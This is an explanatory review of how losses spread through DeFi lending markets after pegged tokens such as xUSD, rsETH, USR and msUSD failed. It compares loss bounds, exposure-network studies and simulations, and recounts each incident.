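| Failed token | First failure | Loss to lenders | Total loss | Advance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xUSD, November 2025 | Lost reserves | $229.6M | $256.4M | $381.7M |
| rsETH, April 2026 | Forged bridge message | $195.3M | $195.3M | $2.94B |
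| USR, March 2026 | Stolen key | $8.9M | $88.5M | $195.9M |
| msUSD, June 2026 | Reserve checks ended | $17.5M | $39.5M | $127.1M |
| USD0++, January 2025 | Issuer cut the redemption value | Under $0.1M | $38.4M | $1.72B |

The 66 percent figure depends heavily on xUSD and rsETH. Without those two, lenders bore about 11 percent of the remaining $235 million, and most of it fell on holders. The 15 events are also the ones in which lending markets overvalued the token, which is when lenders are most at risk. The figure therefore shows that losses can fall mainly on people who never owned the token, but not that they usually do.

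The records also show when the loans were made. If people borrow because the oracle price is out of date, new loans should appear only after a token's market price has fallen below the amount that can be borrowed against it. All the USR loans and 95 percent of the new msUSD loans came after that point, though the msUSD markets had little left to lend. The price of USD0++ barely fell below that amount, and only about $3,000 of loans against it went unpaid.

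The two largest losses do not fit this pattern. Nearly all of the new xUSD loans came before the price fell, and most went to a single address linked to the issuer. The rsETH borrowers pledged newly created tokens at full value. Li and Xu present borrowing after a fall in price as the largest source of loss in their model, but in their data, new loans that clearly followed a fall come to about $9.4 million, or 2 percent of what depositors lost. Fixed pricing may have done more harm by preventing liquidators from closing older loans, though Li and Xu don't estimate how much liquidators could have saved.

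Losses would look far larger on the protocols' own books, because unpaid loans in a frozen market keep accruing interest at very high rates even though nobody will ever pay it. Li and Xu call this "phantom interest" and exclude it. The abandoned xUSD loans they traced individually were worth $67.9 million when taken out and now stand at $1.12 billion on the books. Across three events, phantom interest comes to $1.21 billion, nearly twice the real losses from all 15 events.

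### How well the advance bound worked

The bound adds up the most that each group could lose if the token became worthless:

- the full promised value of all the tokens in existence
- the money that people could still borrow against the token
- the liquidation penalties
- the sound tokens in automated exchanges that trade it
- the same sum for any other token that holds it in reserve

The amount that people could still borrow from each lending market is the money available to lend or the credit that the pledged tokens can support, whichever is smaller. If someone can create unbacked tokens, that credit depends on the market's supply cap instead of the amount already pledged, and a market without a cap could lose all its available money.

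The bound on total losses held in all five events, but this is a weak test because the bound's first term is usually the entire value of the token. Actual losses ranged from two-thirds of the bound for xUSD to about 2 percent for USD0++. The amount that people could still borrow is more useful, because lending protocols and vault managers can change it. That part of the bound held in four of the five events. For rsETH, $194.9 million flowed out, against a limit of $1.37 billion.

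The limit failed for xUSD. Records from before the event gave a limit of $3.76 million, but $33.3 million left the lending markets. Depositors had added $26.3 million during the failure, which borrowers could also take. Even with those deposits included, the outflow exceeded the limit by about $3.2 million. The limit held for USR, but only because it included money that vaults could send to the markets. Of the money borrowed, 93 percent had not been in the markets when Li and Xu took their reading.

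The borrowing limit of $3.76 million covers only money that could still be borrowed, so lenders can lose more than that. xUSD's depositors lost $229.3 million, about 60 times as much, mostly on loans that were already outstanding. The full bound accounts for those loans indirectly, through the value of the tokens pledged against them.

Savers can get a better warning from a vault's published limits. Before USR failed, one vault with $118.9 million allowed up to $25 million to go to markets that valued USR at its promised price. Its savers could have seen that at most 21 percent of their money was at risk. The vault's actual exposure was 1.4 percent.

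Li and Xu repeated the calculation on 30 August 2026 for the 137 pegged tokens that lending markets then accepted. For the 30 with the largest potential losses, a fall to half the promised value would cost between $291.2 million and $52.83 billion per token. Holders would bear most of that loss. The largest figure for lenders in any single token is $1.05 billion, which again counts only money still available to borrow, not existing loans.

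### How much lending was exposed in November 2025

Li and Xu report that another study of the xUSD failure, Wen and Chen's *Contagion through Opacity* (2026), put public lending exposure in the November 2025 cascade at $7.6 million and considered it negligible. Li and Xu's own count of depositor losses is $229.3 million, about 30 times as much.

Most of the gap arises because the two pairs of researchers counted different markets. Wen and Chen measured stablecoin borrowing in Morpho and Euler markets that accepted the failed tokens directly as collateral. Only one market met that condition, and it lent against a version of Elixir's deUSD. Li and Xu get $8.65 million for the same market on the same date, which is close to Wen and Chen's figure, and attribute the difference to accrued interest.

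Li and Xu then searched seven blockchains, using the records that protocols leave when they create a market. This search also found markets that accept a token in another form, such as an interest-earning version. They found $67.8 million of losses on Morpho, mostly on the Plume blockchain, and $161.1 million on Euler and Silo across five other blockchains. One Euler vault on Ethereum, which Wen and Chen's definition also left out, alone had $14.3 million at stake.

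*The xUSD collapse*, by the investment firm CoinShares, also supports the wider search. It reports that Euler markets on the Plasma blockchain held $107 million of xUSD as collateral at a fixed price of $1.27. Because this is the value of the collateral, it doesn't confirm how much lenders lost, but it does confirm that the narrower count missed a large market.

Early estimates were higher still. The Defiant's *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss* reported that the research group Yields and More had found about $285 million owed to lenders. ForkLog published a breakdown by lender that included $68 million from Elixir, marked "in question". The listed amounts total only about $256 million, or $188 million without Elixir. Yields and More warned that its list was incomplete, and debts reported in the first days of a failure are not yet losses.

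The $229.3 million figure is the better measure of how much lenders lost. Wen and Chen's number is accurate for the market they examined, but their study of the larger markets leaves out depositors' losses on Plasma.

### What the model leaves out

Li and Xu's model leaves out losses that never reach a blockchain. The reserves behind xUSD disappeared while an outside manager held them, and the model covers only what followed on the blockchain. Some vaults can also incur losses outside the blockchain. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2025) notes that Morpho's vaults can lend only to overcollateralised markets on the blockchain, but some other designs can send deposits into heavily leveraged strategies or assets held elsewhere.

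The model also assumes that every oracle follows its rule, but real oracles can malfunction. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that in March 2026 a faulty update lowered the price of one type of collateral on Aave by 2.85 percent and set off almost $27 million of liquidations. Nothing had happened to the token, so a model of depegs would not predict those losses. Thinly traded tokens are also hard to price, because there may be only a few small trades to measure.

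The bound assumes that no chain of reserves leads back to the token where it started, so that the sum stays finite. This assumption is doubtful for the xUSD event, the most costly in the study. Chaos Labs describes Elixir as a key participant in a loop that Stream used to create more xUSD, and Elixir's token relied on Stream for most of its backing.

Li and Xu also caution that their bound describes one moment. It can't predict when savers will run or how many will leave. Adding the worst cases for different tokens also doesn't give a worst case for the whole system. Two tokens may give borrowers access to the same idle money, which the sum would count twice. The sum could also be too low, because each calculation assumes that every other token keeps its value, including the stablecoins that the markets lend.

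## Maps and simulations of exposure between protocols

Li and Xu's bound covers one token at a time. Other researchers have tried to map many protocols at once, and some have simulated what happens when one of them fails. They disagree about what counts as a link between two protocols, and their definitions largely determine what their maps can show.

### What counts as a link

*DeXposure* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these maps, built from records on the data site DefiLlama. It covers about 4,300 protocols on 602 blockchains between 2020 and 2025. In this map, one protocol is exposed to another if it holds tokens that the other issued. For example, a lending market that holds stETH is exposed to Lido, which stakes people's Ether and issues stETH as a receipt.

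To draw the links, Wu and colleagues had to identify the issuer of each of 24,300 tokens. DefiLlama lists many of the issuers, and they matched the most valuable remaining tokens by hand. For the others, they compared written descriptions of tokens and protocols and chose the closest match. They treated a token with no good match as its own protocol. A wrong match misplaces a link, and any later simulation will send losses along it.

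The network grew from 388 nodes and 516 links at the start of 2021 to 11,087 nodes and 69,710 links at the start of 2025. Its density, the share of all possible links that exist, fell over that time, but density tends to fall as a network grows, so the decline doesn't show that the risk of contagion fell. The average number of links per node, which matters more for contagion in Gai and Kapadia's model, rose from 1.3 to 6.3. Some of the growth may only reflect better records, since protocols' own developers supply much of DefiLlama's data. The best-connected tenth of the nodes have about 65 percent of the connections.

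The size of a link is harder to interpret, because it measures how much a holding changed over a period, not how large it is. Suppose a token's price stays the same for a week while lending market A holds $100 million of it and market B raises its holding from $5 million to $10 million. The map shows no link for A and a $5 million link for B, although A would lose ten times as much as B if the token then failed. A price change also alters the links, even if nobody trades, because the map measures holdings in dollars.

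In *DeXposure-FM*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on weekly snapshots of this network to forecast exposures up to 12 weeks ahead. The network leaves out dependencies on bridges and oracles, two of those that matter most to lenders. According to the paper, a token counts towards its original issuer even after it has crossed a bridge. A lending market that held bridged rsETH would therefore appear exposed to Kelp but not to the bridge, where the April 2026 failure began. Oracles are missing because a market can rely on an oracle's prices without holding any of its tokens.

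Other maps are much smaller. *Contagion in Decentralized Lending Protocols* (Tovanich, Kassoul and colleagues, 2023) covers a single lending protocol, Compound, which had a separate pool for each token. Each link in its network is a loan from one pool backed by deposits in another. *DeFi Yield Aggregators* (Kitzler, Zarinehbaf Asadi and colleagues, 2026) follows token transfers from two vaults run by yield aggregators, services that move savers' money between protocols in search of higher returns.

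Some researchers look for statistical relationships instead of tracing claims. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Risk in DeFi*, look for types of protocol whose deposits rise and fall together. Sevim (2026), in *Interoperability Effects*, uses regressions to test whether bridge traffic is associated with changes in lenders' deposits.

| Study | What counts as a link | Data | Shock |
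|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Change in holdings of another protocol's tokens | 4,300 protocols, 2020–2025 | Two real collapses in 2022 |
| Shu and colleagues | The same | 283 weekly snapshots | Imposed losses of 30 to 100 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation between deposit totals | 70 types of protocol, 2021–2025 | Deletion of some types |
| Tovanich and colleagues | Loan backed by deposits in another pool | 19 pools, 2020–2023 | Default of one pool, or a price fall |
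| Sevim | None | 15 lending protocols and 53 bridges, 2022–2025 | Five real bridge hacks |
| Kitzler and colleagues | Token transfer | Two vaults, 2024–2025 | None |
| Chiu and Danisman | None | Aave's main version on Ethereum, 2023–2025 | Real price falls |

### Correlated deposits are not exposures

Suppose two protocols hold only Ether and have no claims on each other. When Ether falls by 20 percent, both of their deposit totals fall by 20 percent, so the totals will look almost perfectly correlated even though the collapse of either protocol would cost the other nothing. Overlooking a real exposure because the correlation is low is more dangerous. A lending market that accepts a bridged token may show little correlation with the bridge for years, then in one day lose everything it lent against that token.

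Deposit totals also mix price changes and withdrawals with actual losses, and they can rise in a crisis. Shu and colleagues found that total deposits grew by 46 percent around the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022. They suggest customers were moving money from centralised exchanges into DeFi.

Zhang and colleagues calculate correlations over 120-day periods and combine four measures of them into one index, which rises when more types of protocol move together. After high readings, deposits tended to be unusually unstable over the following 7, 14 and 30 days. However, the index was only weakly linked to how unstable deposits were at the time. Together with two other variables, it explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

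They also score each type of protocol by how far the index falls when they delete it from the network. Liquid staking, Lido's business, comes first. Insurance comes second, although it ranks 30th by deposits. AI agents come sixth, and lending, the largest type, comes seventh. The scores show which deposits tend to move with the rest of the market, so they don't rank failures by the harm they would do. Because each type is a single node, the network also can't show what one lending protocol would lose if another failed.

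A further check supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that removes market-wide movements, and the result differed substantially from their main measure. They expected this, because the second method measures only the relationships that remain. Those relationships are closer to what an exposure map should show, though they still don't show who holds whose tokens.

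### Counting the same money more than once

Someone who stakes $100 of Ether with Lido can put the stETH they receive into a second contract, which wraps it in a more convenient form. They can then deposit the wrapped token in Pendle, a protocol that lets people trade a token's future income separately from the token. Lido, the wrapping contract and Pendle then each hold $100 of deposits, all backed by the same $100 of Ether.

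This repetition distorts estimates of damage. Suppose the only other protocol holds $100 of unrelated dollars. If the staked Ether loses half its value, people lose $50 of their $200, or 25 percent. A map that adds up deposits shows a loss of $150 out of $400, or 37.5 percent. Protocols in long chains of redeposited tokens therefore look more important than they are.

Some published totals are too large to be losses. Wu and colleagues report that exposures in the sector they call asset management shrank by about $1.47 trillion in the week of May 2022 when Terra, the blockchain behind the stablecoin UST, collapsed. But Shu and colleagues put all deposits in the network at $261.9 billion just before the collapse, and the largest net change that Wu and colleagues list for any one protocol in that sector and week is $5.54 billion. Repeated counting or an error in the units could explain part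 of the gap.

Wu and colleagues are wary of removing double counts, because credit always involves several claims on the same asset, and deleting some of them would hide leverage. Their concern is valid for a map of who could be hurt, which should include every claim because Pendle's users depend on Lido. But an estimate of how much money would disappear should count the Ether only once.

A map of flows can similarly count the same money more than once. Kitzler and colleagues traced the dollar stablecoins that a vault at the aggregator Yearn sent to the protocols Aave, Compound, Morpho and Sky. They note that their totals include double counts because they add up only outgoing transfers. If the vault sends $1 million to Aave, takes it back and then sends it to Compound, the map shows $2 million.

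### Cascades that come from the rules

Shu and colleagues run three stress tests on their network, in which the largest protocol loses half its deposits, the five largest lose 30 percent each, or every bridge loses everything. Each affected protocol's loss then passes to the protocols that hold its tokens, divided in proportion to the size of their links. Any of these that loses more than 10 percent of its deposits passes its own loss on in the same way. The simulation ends when no new protocol crosses that threshold.

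This rule passes on the whole loss, however little other protocols hold. Suppose a protocol with $1 billion of deposits loses $500 million, and other protocols hold only $20 million of its tokens. Those protocols can lose at most $20 million on those tokens, but in the simulation they lose $500 million between them, unless their own deposits are too small to absorb it. Losing the full $500 million brings the total damage to $1 billion, and further rounds can add to it. In Li and Xu's model, a holder never loses more than the value of what it holds.

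A link of any size is enough to start this process, so the simulated cascade depends partly on how the researchers drew the network. If software matched a token to the wrong issuer, the simulation can assign a large loss to a protocol unconnected to the failure.

Some links may even point the wrong way. Shu and colleagues report that 98.5 percent of links carry over from one week to the next, so a forecast that simply repeats the latest network should correctly predict almost all of the following week's links. Its published accuracy scores imply that it predicted only about 53 percent. The gap may arise because a link reverses when a holding shrinks instead of growing. If so, the stress test would send some losses from the holder of a token to its issuer.

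The results are more informative about forecasting than about contagion. Shu and colleagues used the same simulation to estimate losses on their model's forecast network and on the actual 2025 network, then compared the two. They did the same for a simple forecast that repeats the latest network. On average, the model's errors were 0.17 to 1.71 percentage points of total deposits larger than the simple forecast's, depending on the forecast horizon. In the fifth of cases where the simple forecast did worst, the model's errors were 1.42 to 3.04 points smaller.

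The researchers conclude that the model is most useful when the network changes suddenly, especially around bridges. That may be true, but testing on the simple forecast's worst cases favours any rival. Identifying the turbulent weeks before seeing the errors would be more convincing. Both sides of the comparison are also simulated, so even a perfect score would not show that the rule predicts real losses.

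The "attack tests" by Zhang and colleagues are more plainly circular. The researchers only delete types of protocol and recalculate their index, which falls by 1.07 when they remove the ten highest-scoring types and by 0.16 when they remove ten at random. But a type's score is the amount by which the index falls without it, so removing the highest-scoring types was almost bound to lower the index more.

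### What falling prices can do

The Compound study is older and covers only one protocol, but the links it reports are much better established. Tovanich and colleagues reconstructed the daily deposits and loans of 422,459 users from January 2020 to June 2023. Most people pledged Ether or Bitcoin and borrowed stablecoins, so the stablecoin pools depended on the value of deposits in the Ether and Bitcoin pools.

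In one set of simulations, each pool fails in turn, for whatever reason, and its deposits stop counting as collateral. Liquidators then close the loans that no longer have enough backing. If the collateral doesn't cover a loan, the pool that made it takes a loss. If a pool then owes more than it owns, its depositors rush to withdraw, and it fails too if it can't pay them. Failures of the Ether and Bitcoin pools usually brought down the most other pools. Most cascades lasted one or two rounds, and all had ended by the third.

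A second set of simulations tested what could make a pool fail in the first place. Cutting the prices of Ether and Bitcoin endangered the protocol only when they fell by about 50 percent or more. If a $50 loan is backed by $100 of Ether and the liquidator's bonus is 5 percent, for example, the collateral covers the debt and the bonus until Ether has lost 47.5 percent of its value. Falls of that size are rare, but Ether had one in March 2020.

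The 50 percent figure is somewhat optimistic, because the simulation ignores the further fall in prices that liquidators cause when they sell. The outcome can also depend on how liquidators divide repayments among a borrower's debts. Tovanich and colleagues tested one version in which liquidators repay each debt in proportion to its size and another in which they start with the largest. The two versions produced the same list of failed pools 96.7 percent of the time. But on 13 March 2022, a failure of the pool for the stablecoin DAI harmed no other pool in the first version, while in the second it caused the USDC pool and several others to fail.

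Chiu and Danisman found that the ten largest waves of liquidations on Aave between January 2023 and May 2025 made up about 80 percent of all the value liquidated. They totalled roughly $714 million, including $258 million in August 2024. Sharp falls in collateral prices drove these waves. Small borrowers tended to lose their collateral first, and large ones in the last two hours before the peak. In the December 2024 wave, three borrowers accounted for 81 percent of the $30 million liquidated.

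Many of the largest positions belong to people who borrow to buy more collateral, then borrow against that as well. Chiu and Danisman identified only 2 percent of borrowers as doing this, but these borrowers' repeated loans made up 20 percent of all borrowing. If the dollar value of the debt stays the same, a typical borrower of this kind can be liquidated after the price of the collateral falls 31 percent, compared with 46 percent for other borrowers.

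The limited effect of these waves on wider markets is good evidence that Aave could handle ordinary price falls, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle the failure of a token. Four tokens based on Ether or Bitcoin accounted for about 90 percent of the value liquidated, and liquidators could resell them easily. The data also end before the failures of xUSD and rsETH. Aave's junior capital shrank from about 10 cents per dollar deposited in early 2023 to about 2 cents in 2025, leaving less to absorb other kinds of shock.

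A test of Ether's price can miss exposures like those in one vault that Kitzler and colleagues studied. The aggregator Cian took in $54 million for this vault, which is based on stETH. In one transaction, the vault turned $2.48 million of ezETH, a token for restaked Ether issued by the protocol Renzo, into $12.35 million of ezETH collateral on Aave and a debt of $9.87 million in another Ether-based token.

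If Ether's price halves, the collateral and the debt both halve in value, so the loan stays just as well covered. But if ezETH falls by 20 percent against Ether, the vault loses its whole stake. A problem at Lido, Renzo or the restaking service EigenLayer could cause such a fall, since the value of ezETH depends on all three. Savers took this risk for a small extra return, earning 4.22 percent a year compared with 2.94 percent for holding stETH. Kitzler and colleagues describe how a loss could spread through these layers but don't simulate one.

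### When the first failure is an exploit

The rsETH theft reached lenders through new borrowing against unbacked tokens, which none of these simulations models. The map that Shu and colleagues use leaves out supply caps, oracle pricing rules and the amount available to borrow, all of which affect the size of such a loss. The Compound model includes the money in each pool, but nobody in it takes out a new loan after the first failure.

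The Compound simulations in which a pool fails for any reason come closest to modelling a theft, because the cause could be a theft that empties the pool. They show what would happen to existing loans. Shu and colleagues wipe out every bridge at once, which is far more severe than a theft from one bridge. Their simulation is also too mild in one respect, because most tokens that have crossed a bridge still count towards their original issuers.

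Sevim describes how a bridge hack could create bad debt on one blockchain and set off liquidations on others, but doesn't test this sequence. The regressions test only whether lenders' deposits were unusual on the days of five hacks between 2022 and 2024, and they show no significant effect. The estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 15 percent in deposits to a rise of about 17 percent. The test also doesn't account for the size of each hack, and it would miss withdrawals made later in the week because it covers only the day of the hack.

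Its other results are also unstable. In the main regression, a 1 percent increase in bridge traffic is associated with a 0.06 percent fall in deposits at lenders on Ethereum, but when Sevim analyses Ethereum separately, it is associated with a 0.05 percent rise. Heavy traffic may be money arriving or leaving, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

Weekly snapshots are too infrequent to capture many exploits as they unfold. The rush to borrow against USR came within a day, so a weekly map would show the markets before and after but not the borrowing in between. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that their data leave out off-chain reserves, where the xUSD failure began.

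The simulations hit the largest protocols, whereas an attacker needs one with a flaw. They come with a warning that a protocol can rank low on their measure of importance and still have a dangerous weakness in its code. A useful test for exploits would combine the chance that each protocol has such a flaw with the damage its failure would cause, but none of these maps includes the chance of a flaw.

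The test in which the five largest protocols lose money together could help show whether simultaneous exploits cause larger total losses than the same exploits would separately. That would require five more simulations, each with one of the initial losses alone, to compare the sum of their results with the combined result, but the published results don't include this comparison. The 10 percent threshold could easily produce a difference. A protocol that loses 6 percent in each of two separate simulations passes nothing on, but if both losses happen together, it passes on the full 12 percent. Real vaults have no such threshold, so the answer would depend partly on a number that the researchers chose.

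## Recorded incidents: which losses spread and which stayed local

Public blockchains record every loan, deposit and withdrawal, so after a failure researchers can work out who lost money and when. Li and Xu did this in detail for five tokens. Lenders lost the most when rsETH and xUSD failed, but the size of their losses is a poor measure of how far the trouble spread. In one of the other cases, lenders withdrew over $400 million and lost almost nothing.

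### Kelp's rsETH

Kelp issues rsETH in return for restaked Ether. Copies of the token circulate on other blockchains, and a bridge on Ethereum holds the originals that back them. On 18 April 2026, a forged message made the bridge release 116,500 originals to a thief. The research firm Delphi Digital put their value at $292 million and their share of the supply at roughly 18 percent. The stolen tokens were genuine, so there was no reason for a lending protocol to treat them differently from any others. But the copies they had backed were still in circulation, so holders of the copies and holders of the stolen originals had claims on the same Ether.

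The thief pledged 89,567 of the tokens as collateral on Aave, where the oracle valued them at $221 million. The thief used this collateral to borrow 82,650 WETH, a form of Ether that smart contracts can handle like any other token, and 821 wstETH, a form of Lido's staked Ether. Li and Xu value these loans at $194.9 million. The thief borrowed nearly two-thirds of this on Ethereum and the rest on Arbitrum, a cheaper blockchain linked to Ethereum.

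Most of the timeline below comes from Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), which several of the protocol's service providers wrote together. Li and Xu give the time when the supply cap filled.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:35 | The bridge releases 116,500 rsETH |
| 18 April, 17:50 | Aave's supply cap for rsETH fills |
| 18 April, about 19:00 | Aave starts freezing rsETH in all 11 of its markets that list the token |
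| 19 April, about 14:30 | Aave cuts the interest rate on WETH loans on four blockchains |
| 20 April, about 02:00 | Aave stops new borrowing against WETH |
| 20 April, about 05:00 | Aave cuts the WETH rate in its main Ethereum market |

The cap took effect 70 minutes before anyone at Aave intervened, but it could not stop the thief from using another 17,426 tokens as collateral on Compound. Kelp acted quickly enough to block a second release of 40,000 tokens. Chitra and colleagues caution that the long gap between the release and the freeze does not show that the thief had emptied any particular market by then.

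### The run on Aave

Freezing rsETH prevented new loans against it but did not recover the money already lost. Aave's pools are shared, so everyone who had deposited WETH in the affected pools faced a possible loss, including people who had never held rsETH. Depositors withdrew what they could, and by 20 April the WETH pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle each held less than $20 that was not out on loan.

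Depositors who were too late to withdraw their WETH could still use it as collateral, so they borrowed stablecoins against it and took those out instead. According to Delphi Digital, Aave's pools for the stablecoins USDC, USDT and DAI were also fully lent out within hours. Individual depositors carried the shortage from one market to the next, as vaults do in Li and Xu's model, but within a single protocol. Aave ended this about 32 hours after the theft by stopping new borrowing against WETH.

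An empty pool also makes sound loans riskier. A liquidator who repays a loan normally takes the WETH behind it and sells it. If the pool has no WETH, the liquidator gets a deposit receipt instead and has to wait for the WETH, so fewer people will want to liquidate loans. Aave's service providers estimated that a 20 percent fall in the price of Ether would have left $169,000 of bad debt on Ethereum, and a 50 percent fall about $101 million.

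On the four smaller blockchains, Aave cut the top WETH interest rate from between 8.5 and 10.5 percent a year to 3 percent. This protected borrowers who had nothing to do with rsETH, but it also gave them less reason to repay and may have kept depositors waiting longer.

Li and Xu's total of 6.5 billion dollar-days for 14 events greatly understates the freeze because it leaves out Aave's WETH pools. The five pools with nothing left to withdraw held about $6.66 billion of deposits, so one day without withdrawals from them would exceed that total.

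Other services were affected for weeks. Kiln (2026), which runs vaults that deposit money in Aave, was still not accepting new deposits on 29 April, although nothing was wrong with its own contracts. On Aave's forum, a depositor on Base who held no rsETH complained that they could not withdraw Ether while their other positions became riskier.

### Who would bear the rsETH loss

After the theft, 152,577 copies of rsETH circulated on other blockchains, and Kelp had saved only 40,373 originals to back them. Kelp had to decide who would bear the shortfall of 112,204 tokens, and that decision would determine how much Aave's lenders lost.

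If Kelp spread the shortfall over all rsETH, each token would lose about 15 percent of its value. Many borrowers had loans worth up to 95 percent of their collateral. A borrower at that limit who had pledged $100 of rsETH would owe $95 against collateral worth about $85, leaving lenders $10 short. Aave's service providers estimated the bad debt at $123.7 million. Most of it would fall on the large Ethereum pool, where it would equal 1.5 percent of WETH deposits.

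If only the copies lost value, they would be worth 26 percent of the promised amount, and lenders' estimated losses would rise to $230.1 million. The shortfall of rsETH is the same in both cases, but lenders lose more in the second because fewer borrowers share it and the small margin on each loan absorbs much less of such a steep fall. WETH depositors on Mantle would have lost 71 percent of their money. Aave's service providers later cut that figure to 51 percent, so these estimates were rough.

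Aave had junior capital for such a loss, but only on Ethereum. Its Umbrella reserve held 23,507 WETH, worth about $54 million. By 20 April, holders of 80 percent of it had started the 20-day withdrawal process. The service providers recommended pausing the reserve, which would stop withdrawals but also stop the reserve from automatically covering losses.

Aave's treasury held $181 million, slightly less than the thief had borrowed, and $54 million of that was in Aave's own token.

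### The rescue fund and the remaining deficit

Several companies and protocols formed a coalition called DeFi United to cover the shortfall with donated and borrowed Ether. TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, reported on 24 April that the copies lacked about 120,000 ETH of backing. A security council on Arbitrum had frozen 30,766 ETH that the thief still held there. TokenLogic expected the thief's collateral on Aave and Compound to yield another 14,168 ETH beyond what was needed to repay the loans. That left about 75,000 ETH to raise.

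By then, donors had pledged 14,570 ETH, and Mantle had offered to lend up to 30,000. TokenLogic asked Aave's token holders to give 25,000 ETH from the treasury, and OAK Research lists this among the commitments to the fund. The thief received 116,500 tokens, not the 152,577 that TokenLogic describes as taken from the bridge. The larger figure is the number of copies on other blockchains.

Some forum members objected that Aave was paying for a mistake without correcting it. One of them, Robby Greenfield, wanted stricter rules for accepting collateral before Aave released any money, because the next failure could otherwise be larger. Another member replied that a rescue should come first when people are already in trouble. Both have a point, and Aave could tighten its rules during the rescue. Greenfield accepted this as long as Aave committed to clear deadlines.

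The thief's loans still looked sound at the oracle's old price, so nobody could liquidate them in the normal way. On 6 May, Aave changed the price through a governance vote to close them, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). Aave later reported that it and Compound had together recovered 106,993 rsETH. A New York court had also authorised a vote on handing over the $71 million of Ether frozen on Arbitrum. Aave reopened its WETH markets in May on the understanding that the rescue money would cover the pools' bad debt.

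Li and Xu found that this had not happened by 10 September. Aave's liquidation had seized all 89,567 rsETH but repaid none of the debt. The seized tokens either went back into the bridge or were destroyed, which restored the backing of the copies. The pools were still missing 82,800 WETH and 821 wstETH, worth $195.3 million at April prices.

The collateral went to rsETH holders, while the lenders' losses remained. Under TokenLogic's plan, only the collateral left after the loans were repaid would have counted toward rsETH's backing. Anyone who kept their rsETH throughout was made whole, but holders who panicked and sold took a loss because the copies traded for as little as half their promised value.

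Aave has not charged the missing money to any depositor. As long as a pool has idle money, a depositor can still withdraw in full. If Aave charged depositors in proportion to the thief's loans on each blockchain, those on Ethereum would lose about 2 percent and those on Arbitrum about 21 percent, based on deposits on 20 April.

The total may also be too low. TokenLogic's figures imply that the thief owed Compound about 16,800 ETH, or $39 million. Li and Xu's $194.9 million closely matches the loans on Aave alone, so it probably leaves this debt out.

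### Stream's xUSD

The failure of xUSD in November 2025 began with a loss of reserves and moved much more slowly. Borrowing against the token peaked nearly 11 days (258 hours) before its price fell. The address linked to Stream took almost all of these new loans, $32 million, from one market on the Plume blockchain. As collateral, it pledged newly created xUSD that it had not bought.

That market ran out of idle money a week before the price fell, which an attentive depositor could have noticed. But this warning sign is often a false alarm. Li and Xu found 173 other periods in which a market was fully lent out while its token kept its peg, so a depositor who left every time would usually have left unnecessarily.

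On 4 November, after the outside manager reported its loss, xUSD fell from $1.27 to $0.06. Lenders withdrew $58.6 million. The lenders who stayed had accepted xUSD as collateral at a fixed price, and they lost $229.3 million. Holders lost another $25.6 million.

Nobody stopped this failure. New borrowing ended because the markets had no money left, and Li and Xu found no later compensation.

Stream had disclosed a loss of $93 million, according to The Defiant, while Li and Xu count $256.4 million in all. The disclosed figure may have been incomplete, and blockchain records do not show how the outside manager lost the reserves or what became of all the borrowed money. The difference between the two figures is therefore not enough to show that the links between protocols nearly tripled the damage.

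### Resolv's USR

In March 2026, a thief who had used a stolen key to create unbacked USR, Resolv's stablecoin, sold the tokens. Buyers then used them as collateral to borrow from markets that still valued USR at its promised price. USR's trading price first fell far enough to make this profitable at 02:35 UTC on 22 March, and borrowing peaked within the hour. Of the money they borrowed, $7.74 million came from Morpho markets on Ethereum.

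These markets held $590,000 of idle money a day before the failure. Another $31.1 million arrived during the failure, because Morpho lets anyone move a vault's spare money into a market within limits the vault's manager sets. The feature is meant to ensure that borrowers can always find funds, but here it kept supplying people who had no intention of repaying.

The failure affected 271 markets on six blockchains. About half listed a related token rather than USR itself, such as RLP, a second token from Resolv, or an interest-earning version of USR. One of the RLP markets then stayed fully lent out for 3,257 hours, or more than four months.

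How much USR cost depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money borrowed against USR and not repaid | $9.07M |
| Depositors' lost principal | $8.55M |
| Everyone's losses, at Resolv's settlement rates | $88.5M |
| Holders' losses at the lowest price, 17 cents | $152.7M |

The largest figure assumes that every holder sold at the worst moment. The $88.5 million figure is more realistic but probably still too high. Resolv offered to redeem USR at full value for people who had held it before the theft and at 50 cents for those who bought it later. Li and Xu could not separate the two groups, so they valued every token at 50 cents. They estimated that holders lost $58.2 million and that borrowers who had pledged the tokens as collateral lost $21.1 million.

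The second row matters most for contagion. Lenders bore about a tenth of the total loss, and most of the rest fell on people who had chosen to own Resolv's tokens.

### Main Street's msUSD

Main Street's stablecoin, msUSD, failed in June 2026 after outside checks on its reserves ended. No funds were stolen. Lenders emptied the main market before the price fell, and withdrew $24 million in all. The token dropped to 16 cents. Holders lost $18.4 million and lenders lost $17.5 million. Almost all of the lenders' losses were on loans made before the failure, because only $350,000 was available to borrow while it was happening.

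A second token then failed: AVLT, which represents shares in a vault run by the company Altura. The vault that had funded the msUSD market had also lent against AVLT, and it withdrew money from the AVLT market to pay savers who were leaving. AVLT holders rushed to redeem, and Altura shut its vault. AVLT fell to 58 cents, though the recorded value of each share stayed above a dollar.

The trouble spread to another blockchain, where an AVLT market that had never accepted msUSD ran out of idle money within 24 hours. Its deposits fell by 69 percent. Borrowers took loans against the fallen token, as others had with USR. So a run caused a new depeg, which gave lenders new reasons to withdraw.

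The market that lent against another token, AZND, was connected to msUSD only through a shared manager and suffered no bad debt. Savers feared a shortage and withdrew their money as a precaution, and their combined withdrawals caused the shortage.

Main Street later bought back some msUSD from its treasury. Li and Xu do not identify any single step that ended the run.

### Failures that cost lenders little

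In January 2025, the company Usual reduced the amount that holders of its token USD0++ could redeem early. The token's price fell to 91 cents. Frightened lenders withdrew $401.8 million, more than in any of the other four events, but they lost about $400 in total.

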